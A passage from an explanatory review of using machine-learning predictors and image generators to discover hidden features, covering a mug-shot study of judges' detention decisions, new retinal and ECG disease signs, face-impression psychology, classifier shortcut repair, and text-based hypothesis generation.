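| Predictor's output | 0.0166 |
| Forecasts and predictor's output | 0.0338 |
| Grooming and heaviness | 0.0131 |
| Forecasts, grooming and heaviness | 0.0246 |

The joint R² of the practitioners and the predictor is about the sum of their separate values (0.0331), which suggests that each used information that the other did not. If both had used the same information, combining them would have added almost nothing. Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that the practitioners did not already know what the predictor had found.

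The evidence for the two named features is less clear. Combined with the forecasts, they have an R² of 0.0246, which is below the sum of the separate values, 0.0296. The practitioners may therefore have responded to grooming or heaviness, as their few mentions of grooming also suggest. The sample is also very small, and a 95% confidence interval for the forecasts' R² runs from about 0.001 to 0.06, so the match with the predictor's accuracy could be a coincidence. All 15 practitioners worked on the defence side, and no prosecutors or judges gave forecasts. It is safe to say that the two features weren't uppermost in these practitioners' minds, but not that they are unknown in the courts.

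### Other explanations for the correlation

Well-groomed defendants may differ from others in ways that affect the decision for reasons unrelated to their looks. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested several possibilities by adding them to the regressions:

- **Substance abuse**, for which they used an arrest on drug charges.
- **Mental health and socioeconomic status**, which separate raters judged from the mug shots.
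- **A baby face**, meaning large eyes, a narrow chin, a small nose and high eyebrows. Earlier mock-trial research had suggested that it might affect legal judgments.

In each case the two features remained correlated with both the predicted and the actual decisions. This makes the alternatives less likely but doesn't rule them out, because many people with a drug problem are arrested for something else, and a stranger's impression of a photograph is only a rough guide to someone's mental health or income. The impressions may also depend on grooming, so controlling for them could remove part of a real effect.

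Money is the hardest of these to dismiss, because the outcome depends partly on whether a defendant can pay bail. If better-groomed defendants have more money, more of them will be released, even when the judge sets the same bail for everyone and ignores their looks. An impression of socioeconomic status is a weak control for whether a defendant can raise bail quickly.

Judges might also be responding to risk, as the law requires, if the face happens to go with it. Among released defendants, a prediction ten percentage points higher does go with a rearrest rate 6.1 points higher. Ludwig and Mullainathan warn against taking this at face value, since police officers decide whom to arrest and may react to faces too. They also set a limit on how much risk could explain:

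1. A ten-point increase in predicted rearrest risk goes with a detention rate 6.1 points higher.
2. A ten-point increase in the face-based prediction goes with a detention rate 7.0 points higher.
3. If the face mattered only as a sign of risk, ten points of the face-based prediction would have to correspond to 0.6963/0.6103 × 10 = 11.4 points of risk.
4. The observed figure is 6.1 points, so risk cannot account for the whole relationship.

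Nobody can observe what the detained defendants would have done if released. For the overall figure to reach 11.4, the relationship between face and risk would have to be nearly five times as strong among detained defendants as among released ones. This would imply a 59-percentage-point difference in rearrest risk between the top and bottom quarters of the predictions, compared with 7.8 points between people arrested for felonies and those arrested for lesser offences.

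The economists tentatively conclude that the predictor has mostly found errors of judgment, but risk could explain more than that suggests. Multiplying the two relationships they observed gives 0.6127 × 0.6103 = 0.37, just over half of the 0.70 to be explained. The calculation covers the predictor's output as a whole, so it can't show whether grooming or heaviness in particular is a sign of risk.

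### The laboratory experiment

An experiment can remove these doubts by randomizing how well-groomed defendants look. Ludwig and Mullainathan randomly morphed synthetic mug shots towards better or worse grooming, or towards a heavier or thinner face, and gave each a random current charge and prior record. They explained the pretrial decision to online subjects, showed them pairs of these defendants, and asked which one they would detain.

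The subjects tended to detain the defendant with the more serious charge and record, which suggests that they took the task seriously. With charge and record held constant, they were also more likely to detain the less well-groomed or less heavy-faced defendant. Changing a defendant's grooming affected the subjects' choices as much as moving the defendant 4 percentile points in the distribution of predicted rearrest risk, and changing heaviness affected them as much as a 6-point move.

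In a real hearing, a person's appearance might influence a judge directly, or indirectly through the person's confidence or ability to speak persuasively. A synthetic face has neither, so the experiment isolates the reaction to looks. The experiment also assigned the faces at random, which breaks any connection between looks and money, drug use or actual risk.

The experiment does not settle what causes real judges' decisions. The subjects were not judges, and their choices did not send anyone to jail. They had only a photograph and a few facts to go on, so a face may have had more influence than it would in court. Ludwig and Mullainathan themselves say that the size of the effects may not mean much.

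Features can also be entangled, so that a morph changes several at once. The direction of each morph was random, so the experiment shows that the morph as a whole affected people's choices. If morphing towards better grooming also made the faces look younger or friendlier, those changes could have produced some or all of the effect. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that the two features may be correlated with some other aspect of appearance. Having separate raters score the morphed faces for age, expression and attractiveness would show how serious the problem is.

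Only a field experiment could establish the cause, and the economists sketch several. One is inspired by Goldin and Rouse's well-known study of orchestras that held auditions behind a screen. Some courts hold hearings by video, and Chicago's courts have changed the size of the monitors that show the defendant, so researchers could vary the screen's size or its distance from the judge. They could also alter a defendant's grooming in the video feed, though the economists expect this would fall into a legal grey area. More simply, they could help randomly chosen defendants tidy themselves up before their hearings.

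### One county and no replication

All the cases come from one county, Mecklenburg, and one set of judges. The county's poverty rate is close to the national rate (11.0% against 11.4%), but its population is 33.3% Black, compared with 13.6% nationally. Judges elsewhere may respond to other features, or respond differently to the same ones.

The results were similar in the lock-box data, which is somewhat reassuring, especially because these data include 4,759 cases from the last six months of the period, when judges detained only 15.2% of defendants. The similarity makes it less likely that the findings reflect chance patterns in the validation set, but we can't tell from it what would happen in another court. Ludwig and Mullainathan recommend using other jurisdictions for any further rounds of the procedure.

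No independent team appears to have repeated the study. The IDEAS database of economics research lists about two dozen works that cite Ludwig and Mullainathan's 2023 working paper, and none has a title that suggests a replication or a direct critique. Other researchers could at least check the analysis, because the data are public.

### Stereotypes and suspicion

Research that links faces to jail can reinforce stereotypes, even unintentionally. A headline that unkempt people are more likely to end up in jail could easily lead readers to believe that unkempt people are dangerous. Ludwig and Mullainathan published only white men's faces for this reason, and used synthetic ones to protect the people who were arrested. They argue that their method is safer than intuition in one respect, because people can imagine a baseless pattern that maligns a group, while the procedure is designed to find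 patterns that exist in the data.

That defence is limited because the data record what police and judges did, so a pattern can be real and still result from unfair treatment. A true statement about how officials treat a group may also harm the group if people misread it as describing how its members behave. The correlation between the face-based predictions and rearrest is especially easy to misread this way.

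Pasquale (2018) objects more generally to judging people by patterns that nobody can explain. He sees no problem with an algorithm inspecting a mountain's surface for signs of diamonds, but he thinks people, unlike mountains, have a right to a well-reasoned explanation of why they are under suspicion. His objection would apply in full to a court that used the detention predictor to decide whom to jail. It applies much less to a study of how judges decide, and naming the features could even help defendants, who cannot challenge an influence on the judge that nobody has identified.

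## What the method has found in medicine, psychology and model auditing

In medicine, researchers can often check the features that morphing reveals against an outside standard. Doctors can measure a feature that appears in a morphed scan or recording, compare it with what they know about the body, and look for it in patients from other hospitals. The mug-shot study had no such standard for its named features, because nobody can look up why judges detain people.

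### Swelling in the retina

Diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the macula (the central part of the retina), is a leading cause of preventable blindness. The most reliable way to diagnose it is optical coherence tomography (OCT), a three-dimensional scan of the retina. These scans are expensive, so screening usually relies on colour photographs of the back of the eye. Graders check the photographs for hard exudates, yellow deposits of fat that often accompany the swelling, but this method misses many cases and raises many false alarms.

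Earlier researchers had trained the same type of network on the same photographs with two different sets of labels. It detected edema with an AUC of 0.74 when the labels came from people grading the photographs, and 0.85 when they came from OCT scans. The photographs therefore contained a sign of swelling that the graders weren't using. In *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) tried to find that sign. They had 7,072 photographs, each taken at the same time as a scan that doctors had labelled.

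To locate the signal, the researchers first cropped the photographs to circles of different sizes around two landmarks and retrained the predictor on each of the 16 resulting sets. Most of the information came from the area around the fovea, the centre of the macula. A saliency map highlighted the same area but didn't show what was different about it.

To find out, they used a CycleGAN, a pair of generators that translate images from one class to another. One generator, g, turns a photograph x of a swollen retina into one of a healthy retina, and the other, f, turns a photograph y of a healthy retina into one of a swollen retina. Discriminators reward realistic results, and an extra penalty requires that translating an image there and back restores the original:

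E|f(g(x)) − x| + E|g(f(y)) − y|

The generators could also copy pixels straight from the input, which encouraged them to change only what distinguished the two classes.

This differs from morphing along a gradient because the CycleGAN learns from the labels without using the predictor. Narayanaswamy and colleagues used the predictor only to check the results, because a CycleGAN can hide information in patterns that people can't see. If the translation swapped the two classes perfectly, the predictor's AUC would fall from 0.85 to 0.15. In a test on 200 images, the AUC fell further each time they repeated the translation.

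Repeating the translation up to four times also exaggerated the changes. The researchers examined the images themselves and saw two changes: exudates appeared or disappeared, as expected, and the area around the fovea became brighter in swollen retinas and darker in healthy ones. The change in brightness was so slight that it became visible only after several translations, and it was best viewed as an animation.

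They then tested whether these two signs could replace the neural network. They measured the average red, green and blue values in ten concentric circles around the fovea and gave these 30 numbers to a small classifier, with or without information on whether exudates were present.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hard exudates, present or absent | 0.741 |
| Colour averages around the fovea | 0.763 |
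| Both | 0.822 |
| All the pixels (the neural network) | 0.847 |

Dell and Rambachan call the share of a predictor's performance that named features recover their completeness:

completeness = (performance of the features − naive performance) / (performance of the predictor − naive performance)

With an AUC of 0.5 as the naive performance, the two signs together have a completeness of 0.322/0.347, or 93%. Exudates alone reach 69%. The two signs have a completeness of 83% when measured against a stronger version of the network, which also learned to predict other facts about the patients and had an AUC of 0.89.

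These figures are impressive but probably somewhat inflated, because they come from the images used for tuning and because 30 colour averages can capture more than the brightness of the fovea, such as the overall tint of a photograph. The sign makes anatomical sense. The fovea is a small pit, and the researchers believe that darkening it accentuates the dip, which swelling would presumably flatten. But they used the scans only for labels, so they didn't check whether the fovea's brightness varies with the thickness of the retina.

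### A new sign in the electrocardiogram

The method also works on signals that aren't photographs, such as electrocardiograms (ECGs). Miller and colleagues morphed ECGs in 2019 but didn't name what changed. Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues, including Mullainathan, named a feature in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (2026).

An implanted defibrillator can prevent sudden cardiac death, but doctors have to decide who needs one. The only predictor in wide use is the left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. This measure misses most of the people who die suddenly. The researchers obtained all 441,614 ECGs recorded in one Swedish region from 2010 to 2016 and linked them to death certificates. As in the mug-shot study, they kept part of the data (here 40% of the patients) in a lock-box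 until the journal had provisionally accepted the article.

Their predictor of sudden cardiac death is far more accurate than the one for detention, with an AUC of 0.872 for death within a year among lock-box patients under 80. Patients whose ECGs had the highest 2.2% of predictions had an annual death rate of 7.0%, compared with 4.6% for patients with a low ejection fraction. Only 13.9% of this high-risk group were known to have a low ejection fraction, so the predictor mostly identified different people.

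To make the morphs, Obermeyer and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder to encode single heartbeats, each recorded from 12 angles (leads), as 512 numbers. They also retrained the predictor on single beats. They then encoded 56 real beats and moved each code along the gradient of predicted risk, a process that took hours per beat and ran for up to 2,000 rounds, stopping early if the risk reached the 90th percentile.

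The high-risk morphs showed several signs that cardiologists already associate with heart disease, such as a leftward turn in the average direction of the heart's electrical activity (left axis deviation). Like the mug-shot study's trial run with age, this is reassuring. The morphs also showed a change that the researchers believe nobody had described before. In lead aVL, the main spike of a low-risk heartbeat drops sharply below the baseline before it ends. In the high-risk version, this drop is gone and the line slopes down gradually, which the researchers call a "slurred" ending.

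They could measure this without human raters. From the top of the spike to its end, they averaged the size of the change between neighbouring voltage readings v, and the size of the change in that change:

first measure = average of |vₜ₊₁ − vₜ|

second measure = average of |vₜ₊₂ − 2vₜ₊₁ + vₜ|

Suppose a sharp ending has the readings 10, 4, −4 and 0, and a slurred one has 10, 6, 3 and 0. The first measure is 6 for the sharp ending and 3.3 for the slurred one. The second is 7 for the sharp ending and 0.5 for the slurred one, so low values on either measure indicate slurring. Software gets the same result every time it analyses a recording, whereas two people's ratings of grooming hardly agreed.

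In real ECGs, lower values were associated with higher risk in both the Swedish and American data, even after controlling for heart rate, spike duration and other standard measurements. In a smaller Taiwanese sample, the relationship was about as strong but not statistically significant. Per standard deviation, the new measures predicted risk about as well as left axis deviation did.

Slurring predicts risk in real recordings that never passed through the variational autoencoder, so blurring by the autoencoder can't explain that result. This test matters because variational autoencoders tend to blur what they produce, and a blurred spike would look slurred.

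One peer reviewer was surprised that a single lead mattered so much and asked whether the morphs consistently changed the same lead (*Peer Review File*, 2026). In response, the researchers trained a separate predictor on each lead. These predictors had AUCs almost as high as the one that used all 12 leads, so the information about risk is spread across the leads even though the visible change is concentrated in aVL. The slurring is therefore better understood as one visible sign of a wider process than as the only thing the predictor relies on.

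The researchers suggest that this process is fibrosis, in which tissue that doesn't conduct electricity builds up between the heart's muscle cells. Many small obstacles would split the electrical wave repeatedly, so the signal would fade gradually instead of ending sharply. Among the few patients who had MRI scans, blinded reviewers found faint, scattered signs of fibrosis more often in those whose predicted risk was in the top 10%. The researchers describe these findings as speculative. MRI often misses this kind of fibrosis, and confirming it would require heart tissue samples.

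The researchers made the morphs from their earlier data and didn't repeat the process on the lock-box patients because it required so much computation and human review. The American data are therefore the best independent evidence for the new sign. A randomized trial is still needed to show whether defibrillators would help the patients the predictor identifies. High-risk patients who already had a defibrillator died suddenly 54% less often than expected, but doctors had chosen who received one and may have favoured people with better prospects.

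### Disease or data collection?

A medical predictor can learn to recognise a hospital's camera instead of a disease, just as a detention predictor could learn from differences in the backgrounds of mug shots. Checking the predictor on data from elsewhere helps guard against this, especially if the equipment differs. The Swedish ECGs came from a Philips system, while the American and Taiwanese ones came from a GE system, so a quirk of the Philips recordings would be unlikely to predict risk in the GE recordings. The retinal study used a single collection of photographs and had no such check.

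Obermeyer and colleagues also tested whether their predictor merely detected poor health. The Taiwanese data record whether a cardiac arrest was caused by a disturbed heart rhythm or by something else, such as lung failure. The predictor distinguished patients who later had a rhythm-related arrest from a control group with an AUC of 0.767, but for arrests with other causes its AUC was only 0.582, close to chance. This supports the predictor's link to heart rhythm, though it doesn't test the slurred spike separately.

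Social habits can also produce misleading features. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review of medical uses, describes a 2024 study in which Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to chest X-rays and to photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye, looking for visible features associated with demographic characteristics and diseases elsewhere in the body. The review notes that the method can't establish causes, and that social and cultural factors may complicate the results enough to require experts from several disciplines. For example, a photograph of the outer eye can show makeup, which a doctor looking only for signs of disease might misread.

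### Individual impressions of faces

Psychologists use the same generators for a different purpose. They usually start with a word, such as "trustworthy", and want to see what a person means by it. Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, in *Supporting Information for Individualized Models of Social Judgments and Context-Dependent Representations*, describe a procedure that builds a separate visual model for each participant:

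1. Generate between 300 and 1,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and keep their latent codes.
2. Ask the participant to label each face as, for example, trustworthy, untrustworthy or neither.
3. Average the codes in each group. Call the averages A, B and N.
4. Generate the face with the code N + C(A − B), where a larger C gives a more trustworthy-looking face and a negative C a less trustworthy-looking one.

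This procedure doesn't require a trained predictor or a gradient. The direction A − B is the same for every face, like the shared direction in GANalyze, but it is specific to one person.

A difference between averages also isn't quite the same as a gradient. Suppose a participant responds only to age, the first number in the code, so the gradient of the judgment is (1, 0). If glasses, the second number, have a correlation of 0.5 with age among the faces shown, the faces labelled "old" will have a higher glasses number on average. When the codes follow a bell curve and both numbers have the same spread, A − B points along (1, 0.5), so the resulting face gains glasses even though they didn't affect the participant's judgment. The two directions agree only if the features are uncorrelated in the faces shown.

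The choice of faces therefore matters. The standard StyleGAN2 portrait model produces mostly smiling people, so Albohn and colleagues first built their test images from photographs of neutral faces and later retrained the generator on 47,724 such photographs.

Their results show that changing one impression of a face can also change another. In the first study, raters judged other images from the participants' models. Each unit of C in the trustworthiness models raised ratings of trustworthiness by about 0.21 points (−0.11 + 0.32 in the regression) and lowered ratings of masculinity by about 0.33 (0.63 − 0.96). A viewer could easily describe these faces as "more feminine". This overlap may be part of the answer for someone studying what trustworthiness looks like to people, but it would be a source of error for someone trying to find out which feature a predictor uses.

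The method also depends on how consistent each participant is. When participants in the first study judged the same faces twice, their two sets of answers had an average correlation of 0.69 for masculinity and femininity but only 0.42 for trustworthiness. Less consistent people had more unusual models of masculinity, which suggests that many of the differences between those models were noise. Trustworthiness showed no such relationship, so Albohn and colleagues concluded that people genuinely differ in whom they find trustworthy. In their later studies, however, consistency was also related to how typical a person's model was for judgments such as attractiveness, which weakens this contrast.

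The visual models also changed with the situation. Participants' models resembled one another more when they were asked whom they would trust to watch their child than when asked whom they would trust to invest their money, and least when asked whom they would trust to fix a car.

In *A generative model to manipulate the memorability of face images*, Rim, Berman and colleagues (2026) tried to change how well viewers remember a face rather than their impression of it. They started with 1,004 StyleGAN2 faces whose memorability they had measured. A network trained only on real faces could predict these scores, and typical-looking faces were less memorable, as they are among real people. The researchers then moved faces through latent space, using a different strategy in each of two experiments. They could consistently make faces more memorable but couldn't reliably make them less so.

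Rim and colleagues suggest that memorable faces share fairly uniform features, while faces can be forgettable in many different ways. If so, no single direction would make every face forgettable. Alternatively, the starting faces may have been already too ordinary to be made much more forgettable. In either case, reversing a change that raises a score may not lower it. This is a reason to search separately for the low-scoring and high-scoring images in a counterfactual pair.

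### Finding and repairing a shortcut

Someone auditing a classifier usually knows what it should respond to and wants to find out whether it responds to something else. One possibility is a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right label in the training images but won't always do so when the classifier is used. Suppose a classifier for blond hair was trained on photographs in which nearly all the blond people were women. A counterfactual image meant to turn "blond" into "not blond" may then make the face more masculine but leave the hair blond. If this changes the classifier's answer, the classifier is using the face's apparent gender as a shortcut.

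The same image can help to repair the classifier. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2023, works as follows:

1. For each training image, make a counterfactual that aims for the opposite label.
2. Have a "teacher", either a person or an automatic substitute, decide whether the property named by the label has really changed.
3. If it has, discard the counterfactual. If it hasn't, add the counterfactual to the training set with the original label.
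4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set.

In the example, the classifier then trains on the masculine face with blond hair, labeled "blond". After enough such images, gender no longer helps it predict the label.

Bender and Morik tested this with their disentangled diffusion autoencoder. They planted a shortcut in 98% of the training images. In one task, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, which nearly always matched the brightness of the background. In the other, it had to recognise blond hair, and the person's gender nearly always predicted the answer. The 1,000 test images contained the four combinations of label and shortcut equally often. Accuracy is the average over these combinations, so a classifier that relied entirely on the shortcut would score 50%.

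| Classifier and task | Before | After retraining | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch, squares | 51.1% | 91.9% | 78.6% |
| Network trained from scratch, blond hair | 74.3% | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| Linear classifier on an existing image model, squares | 73.4% | 92.4% | 87.6% |
| Linear classifier on an existing image model, blond hair | 55.0% | 72.3% | 66.8% |

The first classifier had learned almost nothing except the background, and retraining corrected most of that. On real faces, the network trained from scratch gained only four points. Its lead of 0.8 points over the best alternative is too small to rely on with 1,000 test images.

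In the last two rows, the alternative was to delete the shortcut's direction from the image model's codes. Bender and Morik think this worked less well because large image models store the same information in several directions, so deleting one leaves the others. An altered image changes them all at once. Deleting a direction can also remove part of the feature the classifier should use.

Better counterfactuals didn't improve the repair much. For blond hair, SCE scored more than twice as high as the diffusion autoencoder on Bender and Morik's stricter flip rate. Yet it closed 23.4% of the gap to perfect accuracy, compared with a reported 20.4% for the diffusion autoencoder, though the accuracies in the table imply only 15.6% for the latter. Something other than image quality must be limiting the repair on real faces.

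The teacher can also have too many images to judge. If an image model has 20 directions, a teacher repairing five classifiers with 100 counterfactuals per direction for each classifier would have to judge 10,000 images. Bender and Morik group the counterfactuals by direction, so the teacher would need to make only 20 judgments and could reuse them for every classifier. This assumes that each direction changes the same property in every image.

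### Generating hypotheses from text

Researchers who want to find unnamed patterns in documents use much the same method. Dell and Rambachan describe a 2026 study of child protection in Michigan by Baron and colleagues. Investigators decide whether to open a case against a family, and 36% of them did better than an algorithm that used only the structured records. To find out what the records lacked, Baron and colleagues trained a model to predict case openings from the investigators' notes. They grouped cases that had similar risk according to the records, then compared the notes with the highest and lowest predictions within each group. Comparing within groups is the text equivalent of holding a known feature fixed. A language model named five themes, such as visible injuries or evidence that a child was well cared for. On new cases, the themes had a completeness of about 84%. The best investigators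 were 10.1 percentage points more likely to record evidence of adequate care, which suggests that they look harder for facts that contradict a suspicion.

Dell and Rambachan's analysis of inflation expectations uses HypotheSAEs, a sparse-autoencoder method that Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025. The autoencoder is designed to separate the concepts in a text, much as StylEx is designed to separate visible properties. Researchers train it on texts without known outcomes and use outcomes only to select the features that predict them. This suits projects with many documents but few outcomes, whereas the mug-shot predictor needed a known decision for every training photograph.

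As with images, researchers can test names for text features on new data, and they need to correct for the number of names tested. Even after that correction, the name that scores best on the new data will probably look better than it is, because it came first partly by luck. Dell and Rambachan therefore recommend a further adjustment when researchers select features by their test results.

Morphing hasn't carried over to text so far. Dell and Rambachan know of no clear example in which researchers steered a language model along the gradient of a trained predictor to generate hypotheses. Moving along one direction changes several concepts at once, and adjusting a single feature of a sparse autoencoder doesn't change the text cleanly. Asking a language model to rewrite a note doesn't solve the problem, because the request would have to describe the desired change, which is the hypothesis the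 researcher is looking for.

Text methods therefore compare real documents, which, like real mug shots, differ in many irrelevant ways. A language model can read far more examples than a person can keep in mind, which may partly offset this disadvantage.
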